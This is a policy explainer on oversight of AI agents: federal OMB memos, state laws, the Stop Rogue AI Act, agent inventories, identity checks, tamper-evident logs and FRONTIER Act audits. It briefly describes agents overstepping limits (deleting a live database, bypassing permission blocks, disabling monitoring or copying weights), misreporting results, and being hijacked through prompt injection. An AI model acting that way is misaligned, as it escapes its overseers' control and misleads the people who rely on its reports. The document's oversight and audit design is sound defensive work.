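That signature is perhaps the most useful part for an auditor, because it shows who was responsible and what that person had been told. The independent review is weaker than it sounds, since the reviewer can work for the same agency and even report to the same boss. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the memo with its predecessor and finds that the practices largely survived, though agencies no longer have to offer people an opt-out or give plain-language public notice of the AI.

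The clause on human oversight requires agencies to ensure oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", but it does not require anyone to approve each action in advance. A footnote explains why, giving the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. An agency could presumably comply by having an engineer read every change an agent plans, or by having someone watch a live feed with a stop button. Both require enough staff. Will (2026) reported in October, in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, that an Agriculture Department IT official had called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

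### Deadline, pilots and waivers

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

One of the two exceptions to these requirements is for pilots. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the required practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot.

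The other way is for the chief AI officer to waive one or more practices for a specific use, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency then publishes a summary with the justification.

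### The public inventory

Agencies must also list their AI uses every year and post a public version of the list. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks for details of each use, including its purpose, outputs, vendor, stage of development and data. It includes nine more questions about deployed high-impact uses, on topics such as testing, independent review, fail-safes and appeals.

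Agents could easily go unnoticed in this inventory. The guidance lets agencies report twenty widespread uses of commercial AI collectively, without describing each one, unless a use is high-impact. Most are harmless office tasks like booking travel, but the list also includes generating code and "managing or implementing security controls for information systems". An agency could therefore disclose no more about an agent that rewrites firewall rules across a department than about a tool that drafts emails.

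### Buying AI, and what changed later

Most agencies buy their AI and can do little of this without the vendor's cooperation. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and older contracts that an agency has renewed since then. Before buying, the agency must make an initial judgement about whether high-impact uses are likely. It must tell bidders its conclusion when practicable, and it should ask vendors for enough information to complete the impact assessment.

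The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices and let the agency regularly test and monitor the system. When the agency runs its own evaluation, it should use data that the vendor can't access. OMB only encourages agencies to require a roll-back when a new version performs badly, and only asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. Both would be worth requiring for an agent, since a vendor's update can change what the agent does with permissions it already has.

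M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses at its own option. If a cloud contractor's engineers choose to let a coding agent maintain a federal system, the memo's purchasing rules don't apply to the agent, although agencies must consider whether to make vendors disclose such use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that vendors sometimes introduced AI capabilities that agencies had not specifically required.

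Later documents have mostly added to these two memos. OMB's December 2025 memo, M-26-04, requires contract terms meant to keep large language models truthful and ideologically neutral. The General Services Administration issued a standard AI contract clause around the start of October 2026. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) describes the clause as a deviation from the existing purchasing regulation.

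### How agencies have complied

The latest government-wide inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, 1,818 of them deployed or piloted (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, even though they fell into categories presumed high-impact.

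These numbers reflect reporting practices more than risk. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because it began to count research projects, and only one of them is high-impact. The overall growth rate is also uncertain. Published figures are about 70% and 105%, depending on which 2024 count they start from.

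When the April deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had answered the nine questions for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy each removed the high-impact label from uses that had carried it. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

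Relabelling can be a legitimate correction. The Energy Department's two uses were Copilot products, general-purpose assistants that may well not be a principal basis for anything important. But changing a label takes much less work than completing an assessment, and outsiders usually can't tell whether an agency is correcting a mistake or avoiding the assessment.

An agency's report that it has no high-impact AI uses is weak evidence that it has none. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had reported none, but FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 its inspector general found it had no process for identifying them and had never convened its AI governance board. The inspector general also found a pilot, missing from the inventory, that used AI to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In January, the agency had signed a $300,000 deal with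 the data company Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot. Managers argued that detecting fraud in the loans wasn't a high-impact use, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the list of uses presumed to be high-impact does include detecting fraudulent use of government services. Pilot status might have exempted the agency from the minimum practices, but pilots still belong in the inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had also found in May that the SBA did not consistently publish its AI uses. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

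Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one in effect, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact, and such tools don't need waivers.

A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer remains bound by M-25-21's reporting and yearly recertification requirements for high-impact AI. Those requirements don't apply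 to waivers of prohibitions that exist only in the department's directive.

A statute would be harder to relax than a memo like M-25-21. A bipartisan House bill led by Representative Ted Lieu would require agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to PubKGroup's *Federal Agencies Would Use NIST’s AI Guidelines Under Bipartisan House Bill*. The bill has not become law. The framework, published in 2023 as voluntary guidance, isn't limited to high-impact uses, so a law requiring it could cover agents that M-25-21 does not.

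### State agencies

M-25-21 doesn't bind state governments, and some states have passed their own statutes. Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 (2023) required a yearly public inventory of every AI system in use at state agencies. From February 2024, it also barred agencies from introducing an AI system without first assessing whether the system would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. Texas's SB 1964, in force since 1 September 2025, also requires an inventory, but it requires assessments only for "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are meant to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision about a person's access to a government service.

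| | Federal M-25-21 | Connecticut Public Act 23-16 | Texas SB 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yearly, public | Yearly, public | Agencies report to the state's technology department |
| What triggers an assessment | High-impact use | Any new AI system | Heightened scrutiny system |
| Main subject of the assessment | Benefits, data, rights, costs and risk | Discrimination and disparate impact | Risk of unlawful harm, limitations and data practices |

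For an agent that manages a state's servers, Connecticut's assessment requirement has the broadest trigger of the three, but the assessment focuses on discrimination, which is the wrong risk. An agency could correctly find that the agent does not discriminate without ever considering whether it might delete a database. Texas would probably not require an assessment unless the agent's changes determined who could get a service.

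### A worked case: an agent in the agency's cloud

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits lets an AI agent reconfigure its cloud systems. The agent writes the changes and applies them with its own credential.

If that credential reaches only test servers, the use is not high-impact. The agent's output is the basis for an action, but switching off a test server has no significant effect on anything in the definition. No presumed category applies either, so the agency doesn't have to give the chief AI officer a written rebuttal. The agency could include the agent in a collective entry for code generation. But the agent also applies code, and OMB tells agencies to lean towards inclusion when unsure, so a separate entry is the sounder choice.

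The credential might also cover the login settings of the website where people claim benefits. If the agent can tighten an identity check or block a range of IP addresses there, it helps determine who can use the site. The agency should then treat the use as high-impact, because the list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes controlling access to IT systems for benefits.

| What the agency must hold | Test servers only | Benefits login settings |
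|---|---|---|
| Inventory record | Separate or collective entry | Separate entry, with the nine risk questions once deployed |
| Security authorization to operate | Yes, covering the agent | Yes, covering the agent |
| Test results and risk plan | Not under M-25-21 | Yes |
| Impact assessment | No | Yes, with the reviewer's comments and a signature accepting the risk |
| Monitoring, training and oversight arrangements | Not under M-25-21 | Yes, with a fail-safe where practicable |
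| Appeal and feedback routes | No | Yes, where appropriate |
| Waiver papers | No | For any practice the agency has waived |

Neither file has to include a log of the agent's commands. M-25-21 calls for traceability in monitoring only "where possible", though federal security controls on system changes fill part of this gap. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* treats an AI audit trail as a federal record only in some circumstances, such as when the agency relies on it to make decisions. Even then, some AI records are transitory, and an agency may destroy them when it no longer needs them. An agency that wants to be able to reconstruct an outage a year later should set its own, longer retention period.

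In the hardest case, which falls between these two, the agent can't touch the login settings but can resize or move the database behind the website. Routine changes affect nobody, but a bad one can stop claims for days. The better reading of M-25-21 is that this use is high-impact if the agent's permissions would let it take the website down, however modest its assigned task. The agency could argue that database maintenance isn't a decision about access to benefits, but under the memo, agencies are to consider an AI's potential risks as well as its specific output, and the section on risk expressly includes AI that "performs a background task". By the same reasoning, an agency that starts with test servers and later extends the agent's credential to live systems has significantly modified the use. It needs to complete the impact assessment before it grants the new permissions.

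## Keeping an inventory and a log of AI agents

An organisation can't assess or supervise an agent it doesn't know about. An employee may switch one on, or a vendor may add one to software the organisation already uses, and no rule described so far requires anyone to search a network for it. Those rules also do little to require a record of the commands an agent runs. The Stop Rogue AI Act is the proposal that comes closest to requiring both. It is a House bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and has not become law.

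The sponsors introduced the bill in September 2026, after an OpenAI test in July led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill applies to agents because they act on a network, regardless of whether they make decisions about people or how much computation went into training their models. Its subject therefore clearly includes an agent that only edits firewall rules.

### What the Stop Rogue AI Act asks for

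The bill would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to write standards, guidelines and best practices for AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a release from the congressman's office, these would explain how an organisation can:

- find every agent operating on its systems and track it in a continuous inventory;
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying only on the vendor's word;
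- monitor agents in real time for data theft, behaviour outside approved limits, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent reads;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards should cover "tamper-proof" logs of agents' actions and ways to evaluate agents' security and reliability. The inventory would also have to be machine-readable, meaning other software can search it.

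Most of this concerns auditability, and the power to revoke is a form of human oversight. Impact assessment is largely missing. Testing an agent's security and reliability is useful, but it doesn't cover what happens to a hospital's patients if a reliable agent correctly carries out a bad instruction.

The power to revoke also has limits. Revoking an agent's credential prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent is halfway through replacing twenty servers, stopping it could leave a mixture of old and new machines that don't work together. An agent can also do damage quickly, before anyone revokes its credential. Grigorev, the engineer whose agent deleted his course platform, was watching the agent and could have stopped it. He already knew about the agent, so an inventory would not have helped him, but a rule denying it permission to destroy a live database would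 have. Of the three powers in the bill, "deny" is probably the most valuable for infrastructure because it works before the damage is done.

### Who would have to comply

| Organisation | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | CISA would work to ensure that they apply the standards in their security programmes |
| Federal contractors | They would have to meet the standards for new contracts, though accounts differ on how strictly |
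| Everyone else, including most private hospitals and utilities | Voluntary |

The difference over contractors could matter. Congressman Gottheimer's office says the bill requires contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Axios reports more cautiously that the bill "would push for" contractors bidding for new deals to meet the standards. A company with an existing contract would probably have until renewal to comply, but a company that sells only to private customers would have no duty under the bill.

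In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer claims that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", but most organisations could ignore its standards. Lawler argued that a pause on AI infrastructure would not inventory the agents already on a hospital network or a utility system, but his own bill wouldn't make a private hospital or utility inventory them either, unless a federal contract required it.

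Voluntary standards can still have some effect, because customers can write them into contracts and plaintiffs can cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. But NIST would have a year after enactment to write them, so if the bill became law in the last days of this Congress, the standards might not exist until January 2028.

### The June amendment and the status of both texts

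Gottheimer had already filed similar language in June 2026, as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, H.R. 8800. The amendment covers a machine-readable inventory, cryptographically verifiable identities, and tamper-evident logs of an agent's "material" actions. Published accounts of the September bill don't include the word "material"; Axios refers only to the actions that agents take. If the bill itself omits the word, it calls for far more logging than the amendment did, but summaries often leave out such qualifiers.

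The amendment had a better route to becoming law, since Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year. But the House Rules Committee set a structured rule for H.R. 8800, which means members can offer only the amendments that the committee selects. To find out whether Gottheimer's language survived, a contractor can check the list of selected amendments first, and then the final defence act.

The separate bill has poor prospects. Gottheimer's office dates its introduction to 9 September, and on 21 September IANS still described it as newly introduced. That month, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November election remote. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Anyone looking for its text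 may also need to search for the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act, the name used by a supporter quoted in the sponsors' release.

### Finding the agents

An inventory first needs a definition of an agent. NIST's current work offers a practical one that covers AI systems "capable of taking actions that affect external state". Consilium Law explains this as making persistent changes outside the AI system, such as modifying a database or configuration. The definition would include a coding assistant that pushes its own edits, but not a chatbot that only answers questions.

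This test is easy to apply, but it misses cases where a chatbot writes a command and an engineer pastes it into a terminal without reading it. The risk to the server is much the same as if an agent had run the command, but the inventory would not list the chatbot because it changed nothing itself.

A security team can look for agents through their network traffic and their credentials. Most agents call a model over the network, so traffic to model providers' addresses is a good clue. An agent also needs a credential, so the team can review keys and service accounts (accounts for software) and check the cloud provider's records of what each one did. The traffic check misses agents whose models run on the firm's own hardware, and an agent that uses an engineer's key appears in the records as the engineer. The team also has to keep searching, because an employee can start and delete an agent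 on the same day, and a yearly inventory like the one OMB requires might never include it.

An amendment by Representative Janelle Bynum, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, calls for an inventory that would record each AI model's name, version, supplier, origin, lineage and licence. It would also record an "integrity reference", presumably a value for checking that nobody has altered the model. The amendment also calls for a description of AI agents and their abilities to "read, write, and execute".

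That description of abilities is the most useful part for infrastructure. With a searchable list, a hospital could find out in seconds which agents can write to the network its infusion pumps use. The list should reflect the permissions each agent's credential actually has, because a vendor's product sheet may still describe an agent as read-only after an administrator has given it more access.

### Proving which agent is which

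Software often identifies itself only by a line of text, such as the "User-Agent" header that a web browser sends with its name and version. Any program can send a false header. According to the National Law Review, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent violated the User-Agent header rules while collecting data from Amazon's systems.

Cryptographic identity replaces the line of text with proof that is hard to fake. The organisation creates a pair of linked keys for each agent. The agent's software keeps the private key secret, and a trusted party issues a certificate that links the public key to a named agent and operator. When the agent connects to a server, the server sends it a random number. The agent signs the number with its private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature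 without the private key, and can't reuse an old signature because the number changes each time.

A valid signature shows only that the request came from something holding the right key, not that the agent is behaving properly. A registered agent hijacked through prompt injection will pass every identity check while it follows the attacker's instructions. Identifying an agent also takes more than one name, since one company may have trained the model, another built the agent around it, and a third may operate it. The bill calls for naming both the builder and the operator, which is sensible because the operator can usually revoke the credential and the builder can usually fix the fault.

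### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short, fixed-length value, often called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, finding a second text with the same fingerprint as the first is infeasible.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. If H is the hash function, e₂ is the text of the second entry and h₁ is the first entry's fingerprint, then the second entry's fingerprint is h₂ = H(e₂, h₁). The third is h₃ = H(e₃, h₂), so it depends on all the earlier entries as well as its own.

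Suppose an agent at a water company changes access to the billing database. The fingerprints in this table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | What it records | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14: agent proposes opening the database to the office network | None | a41c |
| 2 | 09:15: system approves the plan automatically; no person reviewed it | a41c | 7e09 |
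| 3 | 09:16: agent applies the plan; one access rule added | 7e09 | d2b6 |

A week later, someone uses the new access to steal customer records. Before investigators arrive, a manager rewrites entry 2 to read "R. Ortiz reviewed and approved the plan". The new text has a different fingerprint, say 19f3. Entry 3 still contains the old one, 7e09, so an investigator who recalculates entry 2's fingerprint finds that they don't match.

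The manager could repair the mismatch by putting 19f3 into entry 3 and recalculating. But the last fingerprint would then be different too, say 50ea instead of d2b6. If the company's auditor received d2b6 on the day of the change, they could tell that somebody had rewritten the log.

Without the outside copy, whoever controls the log can rebuild the whole chain and every check will pass. They can delete entry 3 even more easily, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. The logging software should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone who doesn't control the agent or the log. If it does this every hour, a dishonest operator has at most an hour to rewrite a new entry undetected.

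The amendment's term, "tamper-evident", is more accurate than "tamper-proof". A hash chain lets a person who checks the log discover that someone has altered or deleted a file, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. A company that never checks its log therefore gets little benefit from the chain.

For long logs, engineers often arrange the fingerprints in a tree. An auditor can then verify one entry among a million using about twenty fingerprints, without seeing the other entries, which may contain confidential information.

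### What an entry should contain

The chain protects whatever is in the log, including entries too vague to be useful. "Agent updated firewall" would be permanent and nearly worthless. Besides the time and the system affected, an entry for an infrastructure change needs at least these fields:

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its unique identity and operator | Separates it from other agents and from the engineer who started it |
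| Model version | The exact version, with the versions of its instructions and tools | An update can change its behaviour while its permissions stay the same |
| Authorising person | Who assigned the task, and its limits | Shows whose authority the agent was using |
| Credential | The key's identifier and its permissions at the time, never the secret key | Shows what the agent could have done |
| Preview | The saved plan, with its fingerprint | Fixes the exact changes that the agent proposed |
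| Approval | Who approved which plan and when, or that nobody did | Connects a person to a particular plan |
| Result | What changed, including errors, as the affected system reports it | The agent's own account may be wrong |
| Reversal | How to undo the change, and whether anyone did | Helps staff restore service and shows how long the fault lasted |

The preview's fingerprint also lets an auditor check whether Terraform applied the plan the reviewer approved. If the log contains the fingerprints of both the approved plan and the applied plan, the auditor only has to compare them.

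It is easy to record the model version too vaguely, because many services let customers request a model by a general name and later change which model that name refers to. If an entry gives only the general name, an investigator can't tell from it which model made the change.

Even a complete log entry has limits as evidence. If the agent wrongly reports that a backup succeeded and the software logs this without checking, the hash chain preserves the false statement. The approval field shows that Ortiz clicked a button at 09:15, but not that Ortiz read the plan. An agent's written explanation of a change may not describe what actually caused its behaviour. The log also won't contain changes that bypassed it, such as one the agent made through a web portal with a borrowed password. The best way to find these is to compare the log regularly with the cloud provider's own records and investigate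 any change that appears in only one of them.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST has already begun some of the work that the bill would require. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs an initiative on agent standards. In early 2026, NIST asked the public for information on securing agents, with comments due by 9 March. Consilium Law reports that the request focuses on constrained environments and least privilege, the practice of giving software only the permissions it needs.

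Another NIST project adapts the federal catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays", which select the controls that matter for a particular use and explain how to apply them. NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together. Separate overlays make sense because one agent's output can become another's instruction. If a planning agent tells a second agent to delete a server, a log of the second agent's actions won't show where the order came from. Auditors need a record of the whole sequence, with a common identifier for the task.

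NIST's cybersecurity centre has also proposed a project to explore how organisations could identify agents, limit what they may do and link their actions to a person, using existing standards for signing in and delegating access. A company that already manages its employees' accounts this way could add agents as another kind of account, which would be much cheaper than building a separate system.

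None of this work requires private companies to do anything, and critics think it is too slow. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, quotes one who described NIST's answer to agents as "more RFIs [requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening". Before issuing any concrete guidance, CAISI had planned to hold listening sessions in April on what was holding back AI adoption in particular sectors.

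The criticism is partly fair, because by May CISA and its foreign partners had already advised organisations to give agents their own identities and keep a registry. But this advice is too general for an auditor to test. Someone still has to specify what counts as a separate identity, how quickly a revoked credential must stop working, and which fields belong in a log. These details take time to work out, and a bad choice would be hard to reverse once contracts referred to it. The bill would mainly add a deadline and a group of organisations that have to use the resulting specifications.

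### Why the AI AGENT Act barely touches infrastructure

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) is mainly about competition, despite its name. CyberScoop reports that the draft would apply to online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers a month. It would give their users the right to choose at least one AI agent provider that complies with FTC security and identity standards. These agents shop or post on social media for the user.

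Senator Warner's office (2026) argues that this would let start-ups compete on equal terms with the largest technology companies. Because a consumer's agent may have access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards, it would have to act in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee does. According to Axios, the introduced bill directs the FTC to create independent bodies that would vet agent vendors and assess their security practices.

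Almost none of this applies to an agent that manages a power company's servers. The agent works for the company, not for a platform's customer, and the company's network isn't a consumer platform with 50 million users. A code-sharing site could be large enough to qualify, though, and an agent might use it to submit a change to infrastructure files. Even then, the act would concern the agent's access to the site and wouldn't require anyone to preview the change, approve it or log its effect on a server.

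The two bills also differ on access. Warner's would make large platforms admit agents that meet the standards, while Gottheimer and Lawler's emphasises an organisation's power to keep agents out. A platform subject to both would need to know when a security concern justified refusing an agent that met the standards.

### Objections to the Stop Rogue AI Act

Some of the bill's supporters would profit from it. Congressman Gottheimer's office lists as supporters two AI governance groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, and three companies. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, GoDaddy sells internet domain names, and Infoblox sells tools for managing the domain name system (DNS), the directory that connects those names to machines. Infoblox praises the bill for promoting agent discovery based on "existing internet infrastructure like the domain name system".

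The supporters' commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, since companies that sell security products often understand the problem well. GoDaddy and Infoblox also ask for open standards, which would make it harder for one vendor to lock customers in. But DNS is better at identifying agents that register than at catching those that don't, because a rogue agent has no reason to list itself in a directory. If NIST put most of its effort into registration, it would create demand for the supporters' products and leave the harder problem of finding unregistered agents unsolved. No hospital, utility or small contractor is among the named supporters, so NIST would need to seek out their views.

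The word "material" in the June amendment is a more serious problem. Restarting a test server probably isn't material, and deleting a live database certainly is, but many actions fall between them. An agent might make a thousand small permission changes that matter only in combination. It might try to open a forbidden file and fail, which changes nothing but could be the first sign of an attack. If each company decides what is material, a company with a lot to hide can choose to log very little. Colorado's regulators have already had to draft two competing standards to explain when an AI output "materially influences" a decision.

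Some limit on logging is reasonable because a busy agent can perform thousands of actions a day, and a complete record of them may gather passwords or patient data in one place for an attacker to find. NIST's phrase about affecting external state would be a better starting point than "material", because an engineer can apply it without guessing how important an action is. The standard could require an entry for every change, credential use, refused attempt and read of sensitive data. Companies could then keep lighter records of routine reads.

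The cost to small firms depends on which part of the bill they have to follow. The log is cheap to store. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day, at two kilobytes per entry, produces about 3.7 gigabytes a year. Real-time monitoring could cost far more. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. A twelve-person contractor that maintains an agency's website can't spare that many people, so it would have to buy a monitoring service, perhaps from one of the bill's supporters, or stop bidding for federal work.

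The sponsors' release includes no estimate of these costs. NIST could reduce them by matching the requirements to what an agent can do. A small contractor whose agent can only propose changes, with a person applying each one, could reasonably keep an inventory and a log without round-the-clock monitoring. If the agent holds a credential that can take an agency's website offline at any hour, the contractor needs either someone on duty at all times to stop it or automatic limits that work without supervision.

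## Independent audits of the most capable models

The Stop Rogue AI Act targets whoever runs an agent. Another group of laws and bills applies only to companies that train the largest models behind agents. These developers must document how they control catastrophic risks, and some of the proposals would also require an independent audit.

In an independent audit, an outside party examines a developer against a stated standard. The auditor might check whether the developer kept its own promises or judge whether those promises were good enough. The most detailed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, includes both kinds of audit but requires the second only of the developers that spend the most.

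### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as overseeing developers through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, at what point it treats a capability as dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It must follow the framework, review it every year, and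 publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A developer has to describe its approach to third-party assessment, but it could comply while using very little of it. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, so the attorney general can act against a developer that falsely claims to follow its framework. But the attorney general must first learn that the claim is false, and without an audit that may depend on an employee coming forward.

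New York's RAISE Act is similar, because the legislature amended it in early 2026 to bring it close to California's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
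| Published framework | Required | Required |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 is the newest of the three state laws, and a developer should read its audit provisions first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names all three laws as targets of a clause against new state rules on transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so the reference to auditing points to Illinois's law or to laws that other states might pass. A developer should also check Illinois's thresholds, penalties and dates, which may differ from California's.

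### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to two House committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the six, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. The bill has not become law, and Trahan has since revised it, but the July text is still worth reading closely because it sets out step by step how federal audits could work.

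The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
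| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses |

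A developer with $6 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending over the 36 months would pass the revenue test for the top tier but miss the spending test by $2 billion. It would therefore be large but not very large, and would need a yearly audit but no IVO.

That could change quickly, because the bill reapplies the tests on the first day of every month. Suppose the developer now spends $500 million a month but spent only $100 million in each of the months dropping out of the 36-month window. Its total would grow by $400 million a month and reach $10 billion in five months. It would then have 90 days to retain an IVO, or longer if the licensing system was still new.

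Since a developer must pass both tests, a start-up that has spent $12 billion of its investors' money but earned only $3 billion stays out of the top tier and counts only as a large developer. If it had earned $40 million, it would not count as large either, and would need neither a framework nor an audit, even if it had trained the most dangerous model in the country. California's revenue test has a similar gap. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models, but the largest developers do not always build the most advanced models.

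A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so closing this gap would take another act of Congress. Oddly for a safety bill, it also counts money spent on security and evaluation towards the spending test, so a developer near the line could enter the top tier by testing its models more thoroughly. Testing probably adds little to the total compared with training.

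### Which catastrophes count

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
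- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Ordinary mistakes don't fit this list. Suppose a power company's agent, using a valid credential, applies a faulty network change that blacks out a city for a week and does $3 billion of damage. The agent didn't attack anyone, steal anything or exceed its permissions, so the blackout is outside the definition despite the damage. If the agent had bypassed a permission block to make the same change, it would arguably have evaded its user's control, and the blackout would count.

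An auditor who works from this definition will look for models that help with weapons, attack or escape. This focus is reasonable for a bill about the worst outcomes, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is reliable enough to run a grid.

The definition does cover one kind of infrastructure change made by agents fairly well. Frontier developers use their own models internally, and the bill extends both the framework and the IVO's work to that use. If a developer lets an agent manage the clusters on which it trains models, the agent might be able to disable monitoring or copy the weights to an outside server. An IVO would have to consider whether that could lead to a catastrophe, even if no customer ever used the agent.

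### Auditing a developer against its own framework

Every year, a large developer would have to hire a third party to audit whether it had complied with its own framework. Suppose the framework promises extra safeguards for any model that breaks into a simulated utility network in more than 20% of attempts. The auditor would ask for the test records and confirm that the developer tested the version it released. If the model succeeded in 14% of attempts, the developer would have complied. The auditor would not assess whether 20% was a sensible threshold.

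The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so a developer couldn't publish an empty one. But the bill leaves each developer to identify its own risk thresholds.

The U.S. House of Representatives text is fairly strict about the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and must get timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These limits are understandable when a leak could help someone steal a model, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

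The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

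The first audit may not find much, because a developer would have to hire the auditor by the same date that it must publish the framework. For companies that are already large, that date is a year after enactment. If the auditor started at once, there would be almost no record of compliance to examine.

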